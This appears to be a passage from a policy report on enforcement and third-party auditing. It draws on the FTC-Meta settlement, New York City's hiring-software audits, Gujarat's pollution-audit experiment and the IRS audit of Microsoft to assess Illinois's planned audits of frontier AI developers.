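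In November 2023, after Kelly's ruling, Meta filed a separate constitutional challenge. According to The Record, it argued that the FTC could not lawfully act as both prosecutor and judge, and that a jury should decide such matters. In March 2024, Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to halt the FTC's proceeding while the case continued. He held that Supreme Court precedent foreclosed each of Meta's main arguments, but declined to dismiss the suit because the Supreme Court was then considering related issues in a case about the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Supreme Court later ruled that the SEC must seek civil penalties for fraud before a jury. That ruling helps Meta only indirectly, since the FTC's proposal would impose new duties rather than a fine.

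Neither case had reached a final decision by mid-November 2026. The constitutional challenge has been on hold since June 2025, when Moss paused it at Meta's request and over the FTC's objection, according to Law360's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission et al*. Mealey's *Judge Stays FTC, Meta Dispute Over Privacy Consent Order Changes* (2025) reports that he expected the case before Kelly to resolve most of the challenge.

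In the case before Kelly, Meta renewed its motion to stop the FTC. The government responded in April 2026 that Meta had negotiated the settlement knowing the law let the agency modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026). In November, Meta's lawyer told the judge that his court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

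The FTC has therefore spent three and a half years arguing over whether it may consider tighter rules. The outcome will matter for AI as well as advertising, because Yuan and Swift (2026) report in *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt* that the agency's proposal could bar Meta from training AI on minors' personal data. The delay has cost Meta only legal fees, and the proposed limits have not applied to its use of that data in the meantime.

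### Why agencies settle

Joseph Simons, the FTC's chairman in 2019, said he could either accept an excellent settlement or face years of litigation that would probably win "far less" (quoted in Next TV's *FTC's Simons*). He blamed the agency's limited powers and asked Congress for a privacy law.

The timing supports him. The FTC reached its settlement 16 months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018. Contested cases take longer, and the government can lose them. The FTC went to trial against Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and a judge ruled for Meta in November 2025 (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case*). The FTC's appeal was still pending in August 2026.

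The size of any court award was also hard to predict. Under the FTC's statute, a court must decide whether a company committed many separate violations or one continuing failure, for which each day counts as a violation. At the rate Gray gave, the maximum for one continuing failure from August 2012 to July 2019 would have been about $105 million, and even several such failures would have produced far less than $5 billion. If a court had instead counted one violation for each of the 87 million profiles, the maximum would have been $3.6 trillion, a sum no judge would impose. Gray warned against assuming that the threat of massive penalties was a strong deterrent.

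If the FTC had a 50% chance of winning, the award would have had to exceed $10 billion, or about 18% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, for going to court to be worth more on average than the settlement. This leaves out the value of the settlement's new duties, some of which a judge might have refused to order.

In August 2026 nearly every US state settled with Meta over harm to children, a few days into a trial. Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion and, among other changes, to limit users under 18 to two hours a day on its apps (Smalley 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections*). Some critics objected that the states had won terms that courts would have struck down as unconstitutional if a law had imposed them (Jackson 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). If the critics are right, the chance to win such terms gives an attorney general a reason to settle.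 Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and Zuckerberg did not have to testify.

New Mexico provides the best evidence on the other side. Most states settled their Cambridge Analytica claims for a total of $459 million as part of the August settlement. New Mexico refused and went to trial. In September a jury found more than 43 million violations of state law, partly because it accepted that Facebook's public statements had deceived everyone in the state, not only Facebook users. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $5,000. The judge set the total at $25 billion. Smalley (2026) reports in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* that the initial award was $220 billion.

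The two results are not directly comparable, because New Mexico's case also covered statements about misinformation and hate speech. Meta plans to appeal, and the award may shrink. But Meta's lawyers had argued for no more than $3.4 billion, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026), and even that would be more than seven times the total the other states received over Cambridge Analytica. Interest of 15% a year, about $3.75 billion on the full award, makes delay expensive for Meta, unlike in the FTC's case.

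The trial judge also found that Zuckerberg knew of the deception and that the company's investigation of outside apps after the scandal was "willfully ineffective". Before anyone had tested such evidence in court, the FTC had released the company's officers from the consumer protection claims it knew about.

Simons was probably right that $5 billion was more than the FTC could safely expect from a court in 2019. New Mexico had a different statute, a jury and seven more years of evidence, none of which the FTC could count on. The settlement's non-financial terms are harder to defend. The agency might have got a narrower release and a clear clause on later modification, which would have been small concessions for Facebook at the time. Facebook did have reason to resist narrowing the release of its officers, since their liability was personal.

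An attorney general who settles with a frontier developer will face the same trade-off with much less money at stake. With the penalty capped at $1 million, a trial will rarely be worth its cost, so the duties in the settlement will matter more than the payment. The developer will also have to consider other states, because a settlement with California would not by itself stop New York or Illinois from suing over the same conduct under their own laws, as New Mexico did when most of the country had settled.

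### Repeat offending after settlements

The government has also accused Google, Upromise and LifeLock of breaking FTC privacy or data security orders, in each case within a few years of the company's settlement. These are only the cases that the FTC pursued, so they cannot show how often companies break such orders.

There are larger counts of repeat cases in other fields. A 2011 *New York Times* analysis of 15 years of SEC enforcement found at least 51 cases, across 19 Wall Street firms, in which a firm had broken fraud laws it had previously agreed not to violate. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before.

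Monaco's figure is a share of settlements, not the chance that a company will reoffend after settling. A global bank with 200,000 employees has many more opportunities to break the law than a small firm, and some of the later offences had little to do with the earlier ones. Companies under an order must also report more, so agencies may catch violations that they would miss at other companies.

Testing whether settlement itself leads to repeat offending would require comparing companies that settled with similar companies that lost at trial. Few companies of the second kind exist, because large firms seldom let a case reach a verdict. The counts therefore give no reason to think that a trial would have stopped Facebook from offending again, but they do show that many large companies act as if they can survive breaking an earlier settlement.

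## Outside audits in New York City, Gujarat and Illinois

Facebook chose and paid the firm that assessed its privacy programme, and the firm used criteria that Facebook's managers had written. From 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit by an outside body, which the developers will also choose and pay. There is already evidence on how such audits turn out from New York City, which has required them for hiring software since 2023, and from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists tested what happens when factories stop choosing and paying their pollution auditors.

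### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. An employer in New York City may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The city passed the law in 2021 and, after two delays, began enforcing it in July 2023.

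The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Its main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can still comply while using the tool, though other discrimination laws also apply.

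Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a human decision. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or restaurants.

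The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, while others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, or posted the report where the students did not find it. The study's title refers to this problem: outsiders can count the companies that comply but cannot tell how many were required to. The researchers arranged for emails to be sent to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City, a change that a count of published audits would not show.

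The reports that employers did publish were nearly all favourable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but employers have a reason to hide them. Local Law 144 does not prohibit a low ratio, but posting one could help someone who sues under federal discrimination law. The city's fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination suit can cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

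### How the city enforced it

The New York State Comptroller, who reviews how well government agencies work, published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department had checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence, and how employers had posted the results.

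These were potential violations, and a proper investigation might find that some were not violations. But the sample probably understates the wider problem, because it included only companies that had published an audit and so missed any employer covered by the law that had posted nothing.

The department had a formal workbook for such checks and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither. It also relied on complaints from the public, and three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Fixing the helpline would help only a little, because applicants seldom know that software has screened them. The Cornell researchers knew of no complaints when they published.

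Those researchers had thought that the law did not let the department investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department replied that it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations, but the lack of evidence is a weak argument when so few complaints could reach it. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, look for unreported violations, or fully investigate those the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper reports the same main findings.

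The City Council has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, in New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

DLA Piper's advice to employers shows how an experienced party can prepare for an audit. It suggests that they have outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing audits, because legal privilege may keep the review confidential. An employer can then learn about its failures without creating a document that a regulator or a plaintiff could easily obtain. This may do some good if the employer fixes those failures. Frontier developers have time to do the same, and Levi and colleagues suggest that they consider a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins.

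### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In New York, a second reader's findings differed from the published audits, but that reader had only the same documents. In Gujarat, researchers could measure for themselves what the auditors were supposed to have measured.

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because ordinary inspections had failed to control industrial pollution. Factories with high pollution potential had to have an audit every year. The auditors visited in three different seasons, took samples of air and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

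*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that the scheme had serious safeguards on paper. Members of an audit team needed relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify each team every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports and close a factory that failed to submit an audit report.

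Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

The researchers confirmed this by sending independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The engineers found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported roughly 85%. The gap was widest for particulate matter, the soot and dust from factory boilers. Auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit, and the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Inventing a figure slightly below the limit saved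 the cost of a test and attracted no attention.

An auditor's choice can be written in the same way as a company's choice to break a rule. Let V be what the auditor gains by pleasing the client, mainly future work. Let q be the chance that someone catches a false report, and L what the auditor loses if that happens. A false report pays when

V > q × L

Under the ordinary system V was large, because a factory could switch to a more lenient auditor. L was also large, because an auditor could lose its certification. But the regulator hardly looked at the reports, so q was close to zero and the threat of losing certification had little effect.

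### The experiment

The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 factories that qualified for these audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years and left the others under the old one.

Under the new system, each factory had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks. Auditors knew that back-checks happened but not when or where.

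In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Random assignment and central payment removed most of V, because auditors could no longer win work by being lenient. The back-checks raised q. The higher fee and the accuracy bonus raised L by giving auditors more to lose. The researchers expected the parts to depend on one another. For example, a higher fee without back-checks might have given auditors more money for the same invented figures.

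Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution in the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the new scheme. Some false reporting continued, as 39% of the particulate readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

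In a survey about six months after the last audit visits, average emissions at factories under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest factories cut their emissions most.

They had good reason to, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories that submitted audits. Accurate reports could change behaviour because factory owners believed the regulator would act on them.

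The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, although the researchers found some non-experimental evidence that the bonus helped by itself. The changes also did not address factories that submitted no report. About 30% of factories under the new system submitted none in each year, similar to the rate under the old system. As in New York City, improving the auditors could not solve the problem of missing audits.

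### What the regulator did with the results

Factory owners had meanwhile gone to court to end the audits. They complained that the scheme was useless because the regulator had never used the reports, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016). Some factories had been buying unreliable reports, so the industry was partly responsible for the problem. In 2010 the High Court ruled against the owners and ordered the regulator to use the reports.

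The regulator's leaders approved a new version of the scheme in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that supported the study. The new version would assign factories to auditors at random, pay the auditors a fixed fee and have academic auditors re-check their work. Software now makes the assignments, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence who audits which factory. The reform took three years to introduce, even with a supportive regulator and evidence from a randomised trial. A permanent scheme run by officials may work less well than a two-year trial supervised by researchers.

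### The Illinois audit

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires the audit from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frontier AI frameworks. That section also requires developers to publish transparency reports and bars them from making materially false statements about risk.

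The table sets the Illinois terms beside the other schemes.

| | New York City | Gujarat, ordinary system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The employer | The factory | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | The employer | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed rate, with a bonus for accuracy in the second year | The developer, but payment cannot depend on the result |
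| What competence does the auditor need? | Expertise, and no financial stake in the employer or the result | State certification, relevant degrees and experience | The same | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with frontier safety experts |
| Where does the report go? | A summary on the employer's website | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | A redacted copy on the developer's website and to the state |
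| Who re-checks the work? | The city, mainly after complaints | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | Nobody has a duty to |
| What does the auditor measure? | Selection rates | Pollution | Pollution | Whether the developer "substantially complied" |

Illinois has avoided one of New York City's main mistakes. In New York City, an employer can decide that the law does not cover its software, and no outsider can tell whether it is right. In Illinois, coverage depends on computing power and revenue. Large frontier developers must also register, and the state will publish a list of those that register, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a developer on that list publishes no audit, anyone will be able to notice, and the Attorney General can sue.

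Illinois's rules on payment are weaker than they look. A developer may not make the auditor's fee or its size depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These terms stop a developer from openly buying a good report. But Gujarat's factories had subtler influence over their auditors because they could hire someone else the next year, and Illinois still lets developers do the same. V therefore stays high in the formula.

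Illinois also lacks three safeguards that were not enough in Gujarat's ordinary system. The state does not license auditors, does not limit how long one may serve the same client, and cannot use the act to disqualify an auditor that files a false report. The act's civil penalties apply only to developers. An auditor could still face claims under other laws, such as fraud claims, but only if someone discovered the problem.

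The state will find that difficult, because the developer may redact trade secrets and material that bears on security before the Attorney General receives the report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The act exempts any full reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislators may have expected it to obtain some. The Attorney General could probably obtain the full report as evidence in a lawsuit, but the state would first need grounds to sue, and those may be in the redacted material.

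The auditor itself has better access. Under the text the Illinois General Assembly passed, it may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can, however, require the auditor to read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. There are good reasons for these limits, since an audit may involve details of tests for biological weapons risks or of how the company protects its model weights. But an auditor with few notes will have little evidence to show anyone who later questions the audit.

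The act refers to "materials" and does not mention the model. A developer could argue that an audit of compliance needs only documents, while an auditor might want to run the model to check whether a promised safeguard works. Auditors and developers will probably settle this in private during the first audits, when the auditors will want the developers to renew their contracts.

Public scrutiny may make up for some of this. Only a few companies qualify, so journalists and researchers can read every report. The lead auditor must sign each report, which must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the kind of information they reviewed. A well-known firm also has more to lose from a scandal than Gujarat's small audit firms did. PwC had a reputation to protect and still gave Facebook's programme a favourable assessment in 2017, but outsiders could read only a heavily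 redacted version. The benefit of publication in Illinois will therefore depend on how much the developers redact.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and only five senators voted against it. The companies may welcome a check that they expect to pass and that also burdens less careful rivals. They may also support the bill because they would choose the auditor.

### Who could do the audits

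Probably fewer than a dozen companies count as large frontier developers, so there will be few audits, and the state will need only a handful of competent audit teams, whereas Gujarat's regulator needed dozens. But competent auditors are scarce, because they must understand both how to check a company's internal controls and how frontier models fail.

Accounting firms have the first skill. Most people with the second are current or former employees of the developers, or work at a few specialist organisations such as METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Those organisations usually depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Testing a model is also a different job from deciding whether a company followed its own procedures for a year.

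The act requires an auditor to have experience of "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in frontier safety, so an accounting firm could meet that part of the test with hired specialists. This should help developers find an auditor, but it also means that the number of firms willing to sign a report may grow much faster than the number able to challenge a developer's engineers.

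The shortage also makes independence harder. If six developers hire from four audit firms, a specialist firm that loses one client could lose a third or more of its frontier work, which gives that client strong leverage over the firm. The lost fee would matter little to a large accounting firm, but that firm may also sell the developer tax advice or consulting. The act does not make clear whether such contracts count as a forbidden financial interest. It is also unclear whether the ban covers an individual auditor who still owns shares in a former employer, though the audit report must disclose that person's conflicts.

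Ninia Linero of TechNet, a trade group, told legislators that the law would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The objection is fair, although TechNet opposes most rules of this kind. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but those standards come from fields with long experience of what a good audit looks like, and frontier safety has little such experience.

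Financial auditing had a similar gap until 2002, when, after a series of accounting scandals, the US Congress put the auditors of listed companies under a separate oversight body that decides who may do the work, investigates them and can fine them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress rejected that. No such body oversees the auditors of frontier AI. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and supervise the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar system is feasible.

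A federal licence could affect Illinois directly, because a developer may satisfy the state's law by following a federal standard that the state has approved, but only if that standard requires audits at least as strict as the state's. Until then, nobody decides in advance which auditors are qualified. Morrison Foerster advises developers to identify possible auditors before 2028, so the companies will make the first judgements about who is competent to audit them.

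### Why a safety framework is harder to re-check than a chimney

The back-checks worked because a second engineer could go to the same chimney, measure the same pollutant and get a comparable number. Emissions vary from day to day, but across many readings an honest auditor's figures will not be consistently lower than the engineer's. The researchers could therefore score auditors on honesty and pay them accordingly.

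Parts of a frontier AI framework allow something similar. A second auditor can check a definite promise, such as a fixed period of outside testing, against the company's records. If the developer promised to run a particular test, a second team could repeat it, as long as the developer had kept the same version of the model. The act does not require this, and the two results could differ if one team tried harder to draw out the model's abilities.

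An Illinois auditor mainly judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any "material deviations". If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards against the theft of model weights, one honest auditor may accept the company's controls while another thinks them too weak for that kind of model. No further measurement can settle which of them is right. If the state paid auditors according to how closely they agreed with a second reviewer, they would have a reason to guess what the reviewer would write, and the safest guess would usually be that the company had complied.

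A frontier auditor who wants to please a client therefore has less need to invent anything than an auditor in Gujarat, where false reports required false numbers. The frontier auditor can call a broken promise immaterial, and the developer can supply a reason for thinking so. This lowers q further, because even someone who saw the whole file might be unable to show that the auditor had acted dishonestly.

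The small number of frontier developers would also make false audits harder to detect. The researchers in Gujarat compared hundreds of readings, so a pattern of false ones stood out even though any single error might have been innocent. A 20% back-check of six developers would cover about one audit a year. The state could re-check all six at a cost that would be small relative to the companies' revenue, but it would still have only six pairs of opinions to compare. Random assignment would be awkward too, since a developer might get an auditor that also works for its closest competitor and has seen that company's secrets.

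An honest audit could also miss the danger. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company might do everything in its framework, have an auditor confirm it, and still release something risky. An Illinois auditor will check a developer against promises the developer wrote, whereas Gujarat's auditors checked factories against limits that the factories had not set.

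Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because accurate reports could lead to a loss of power or water, but in Illinois an accurate report can lead to a penalty that a large developer may find cheaper than complying. The threat of publicity may add to the pressure. An auditor's signed finding that a developer broke its own safety promises would give customers, employees and other states' attorneys general a detailed account from someone who has seen the company's files, which they seldom have.

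## The US tax authority's audit of Microsoft

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has its own examiners, so it does not depend on an auditor whom the company chooses and pays. It can demand documents and has long experience of disputes with large companies. Since about 2007 it has been examining how Microsoft moved profits to Puerto Rico, and the two sides still disagree about how much tax the company owes.

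Tax audits are confidential, so the public rarely learns how one went. Parts of the Microsoft audit reached open court, and ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reconstructed the audit in 2020 from court documents, public records requests and interviews with current and former IRS employees. Microsoft declined to discuss its taxes in detail but said that it "follows the law" and has always paid what it owes.

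### The Puerto Rico factory

Microsoft had a factory in Humacao, Puerto Rico, where about 85 employees copied Windows and Office onto CDs. It was there because of a tax break due to expire after 2005. An internal memo from 2003 described closing the factory as the obvious choice, since CDs cost between 1.4 and almost three times as much to make there as through an outside supplier. The next year the accounting firm KPMG persuaded Microsoft to keep the factory and build a much larger tax plan around it. A new Puerto Rican subsidiary would buy the rights to Microsoft's technology for North and South America, which would entitle it to a share of the profits there.

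The IRS calculated that the subsidiary would pay its parent about $31 billion over ten years and receive almost $70 billion. Puerto Rico agreed to tax the company at no more than 2% in return for 46 extra jobs. The US rate was 35%, so the US tax on the $39 billion difference would have been about $13.7 billion.

US law allows such deals between parts of one company if the price is what unrelated companies would have agreed on. Setting that price is called transfer pricing. No company of Microsoft's size had sold anything comparable, so KPMG's economists used models to estimate a price. The IRS thought the subsidiary had paid far too little. The IRS's lead auditor testified that Microsoft had assumed 4% growth for tax purposes while telling investors to expect 10% to 12%. Microsoft maintained that the subsidiary was a real business with real risks. No court has ruled on the price.

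To challenge a price that had no market comparison, the IRS had to learn Microsoft's business almost as well as Microsoft knew it. An attorney general trying to prove that a developer's safeguards were not "appropriate" would have the same difficulty.

### The IRS hires a law firm

The IRS first finished the audit in May 2011, proposing a much smaller change than it later sought, according to Fortune (2023). That month Samuel Maruca, a lawyer who had spent decades advising corporations on transfer pricing, joined the IRS to lead a new unit for international deals within companies. He built a team of about 60, half of them from outside the agency. Maruca and his adviser Eli Hoory thought the first auditors had accepted too many of Microsoft's numbers. The IRS withdrew its findings in early 2012, and Hoory took over the audit.

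When Hoory presented his case in January 2014, Microsoft declined to discuss a compromise and asked the IRS to finalise its findings so that the company could take them to the agency's Office of Appeals, which settles disputes according to the risk of losing in court. If an appeals officer thinks the IRS has a 30% chance of winning, the officer may accept 30 cents on the dollar. The IRS's inspector general reported in 2016 that appeals had cut the tax due in transfer pricing audits by an average of 81%. A company that knows this has little reason to concede anything to the auditors. Galanter described this kind of knowledge about the next stage as one of the advantages of experience.

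The IRS can make a company skip the Office of Appeals and go straight to the US Tax Court, where proceedings are public. In March 2014 Hoory told Microsoft the agency was considering this. Two months later the IRS signed a $2.2 million contract with Quinn Emanuel, a leading litigation firm that charged more than $1,000 an hour for each of two partners. Maruca and Hoory believed the IRS had lost big cases partly because it could not tell a judge a persuasive story. With the contract, the IRS was trying to match the specialist lawyers Microsoft already had from Baker McKenzie. Hoory later confirmed in court that the IRS had never before hired an outside law firm to help conduct an audit.

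The IRS was also running out of time. By law, it has three years to complete an audit unless the company agrees to an extension. Microsoft had agreed to several extensions while it hoped to settle, but now it refused. It had sent more than a million pages, but according to Hoory many were irrelevant, and he thought important documents were missing. In October 2014 the IRS issued a "designated summons", a demand for documents and interviews that pauses the time limit while a court considers it. The agency had not used this power between 1996 and Maruca's arrival.

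### Microsoft's resistance in court

The IRS had hired Quinn Emanuel to get better lawyers, but this gave Microsoft something new to litigate. When the agency sued in Seattle to enforce the summons, Microsoft argued that only IRS employees could question witnesses and that the firm was in effect running the audit. It also objected that Quinn Emanuel represented competitors such as Google. In a separate suit in November 2014, Microsoft sought details of the firm's role (Fortune 2014).

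Microsoft also had a wider choice of lawyers. The IRS had first wanted David Boies, who had won the Justice Department's antitrust case against Microsoft, but he had a conflict of interest. For the hearing in August 2015, Microsoft hired Philip Beck, who had replaced Boies as the government's lawyer in that case.

Judge Ricardo Martinez ruled for the IRS. He was "troubled" by its hiring of Quinn Emanuel but found that the firm had a limited role under the agency's supervision. Microsoft then withheld some documents, most of them involving KPMG, as privileged tax advice. The IRS replied that the arrangement was a tax shelter, and the law gives advice on tax shelters much less protection. In May 2017 the judge decided to read the documents privately before ruling, and he had still not ruled by early January 2020.

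Delay was therefore Microsoft's clearest advantage, though the company did not cause all of it. The IRS spent four years on an audit that it then withdrew, and the judge took years to rule on the documents. Delay can cost a taxpayer money, because the IRS can charge interest on unpaid tax. But the delay gave Microsoft and its allies time to seek limits on the IRS's powers while the audit was stalled.

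### How Congress limited the agency

In the autumn of 2015 Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups formed the Coalition for Effective and Efficient Tax Administration. It hired lobbyists at the accounting firm PwC. One of them, the former Treasury official Pam Olson, soon met for two hours with the head of the IRS division that audits large corporations. The coalition asked Congress to make it harder for the IRS to block appeals or use the designated summons, and to stop outside lawyers from questioning witnesses. Hoory had used or threatened to use each of these powers against Microsoft.

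The coalition warned that the tactics might spread to small businesses, but the IRS had rarely used them even on large ones. From 2010 to 2019 it blocked appeals in 13 cases besides Microsoft's and used the designated summons in one. In roughly the same period it completed about 18,000 audits of corporations with more than $1 billion in assets.

The Taxpayer First Act, which became law in July 2019, included milder versions of the proposals. It requires the IRS to follow a new procedure, and report to Congress, when it blocks an appeal or designates a summons. It also bars the IRS from letting an outside lawyer question a witness under oath. Microsoft had lost its court challenge to the IRS's use of outside lawyers, but its allies got the rule changed for later cases. This closely fits Galanter's account of playing for rules, except that the new rule limits the enforcer and leaves the companies'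 duties unchanged.

The lobbying probably mattered, since the act dealt with the three tools the coalition had named. But the act was a broad reform that passed with large majorities, and some legislators may have had their own objections to letting a private firm with rival clients take part in a tax audit.

Budget cuts may have weakened enforcement more than the act did. By 2015 Congress had cut the IRS's yearly budget by $1.5 billion from its 2010 peak, and the agency lost more than a third of its enforcement staff over the decade. In 2010 it audited nearly all corporations with over $20 billion in assets, but in 2018 it audited under half. Audits of these corporations that ended in disagreement fell from 185 to 25. In 2016 the agency considered a designated summons against Facebook and let the deadline pass, although its team had not finished gathering facts. This was three years before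 the act restricted the summons, so the agency had already become more cautious.

### The demand for $28.9 billion

On 26 September 2023 the IRS told Microsoft that it was seeking $28.9 billion in tax for 2004 to 2013, plus penalties and interest. Microsoft said that taxes it had already paid under the 2017 tax law would reduce this by about $10 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS’s $28.9 Billion Tax Claim Against Microsoft, Explained*. Analysts quoted there expected the company to pay much less, and only after years of appeals.

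In its accounts for the quarter that ended in March 2026, Microsoft said that it would contest the demand through the IRS's administrative appeals office and, if necessary, in court. Microsoft therefore has access to the appeals process that Hoory had considered closing to it. The IRS was also still auditing the years 2014 to 2017. In a letter included in Microsoft's annual report, published in July 2026, its auditor Deloitte noted that the company had settled part of the IRS audits but that some transfer pricing issues remained unresolved.

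If the appeals office reduced the $28.9 billion by the 81% average, Microsoft would owe about $5.5 billion before interest, or 3.5% of its operating income for the 2026 financial year. The reduction may be smaller, because Hoory's team gathered far more evidence than most audit teams do. Still, the average gives even a company with a weak case a reason to go to the appeals office.

Going straight to court would have avoided that discount but not the delay. The IRS kept Coca-Cola, among other companies, out of its appeals office, and Randall (2026), in *Coca-Cola's $20B tax fight reaches federal appeals court this week*, reported in June that their dispute had lasted a decade.

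The IRS's extra effort made a difference. A specialist team replaced a modest adjustment with the largest audit by dollar amount in the agency's history, and the agency won its main court fight over outside lawyers. But it has not been able to get a final decision in the 21 years since the deal.

### Banks that lobby and brokers that are large

Few companies have as much at stake in an audit as Microsoft, so its case may not be typical of how agencies treat large firms. Statistical studies of banks and stockbrokers cover many more cases.

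Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, studied US commercial and savings banks around the 2008 financial crisis. The three federal bank regulators were 44.7% less likely to take severe action, such as ordering a bank to stop an unsafe practice, against banks that lobbied. In a Cato Institute brief of the same title, Lambert adds that each extra year of lobbying experience lowered the probability of such action by 11.4%. This is one of the few results that measure experience itself, which the studies of win rates in court could not separate from wealth.

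Banks that lobby differ from other banks in many ways, and those differences could look like an effect of lobbying. In a 2015 working paper, Lambert controlled for measures of each bank's financial health that regulators use. Lambert also predicted lobbying from the distance between a bank's headquarters and Washington, and from the number of offices the bank had at the start. This removes the bias only if distance and early size affect enforcement through lobbying alone. Early size is the weaker choice, because regulators might treat a big bank differently for other reasons, though the result held when Lambert left out the large banks.

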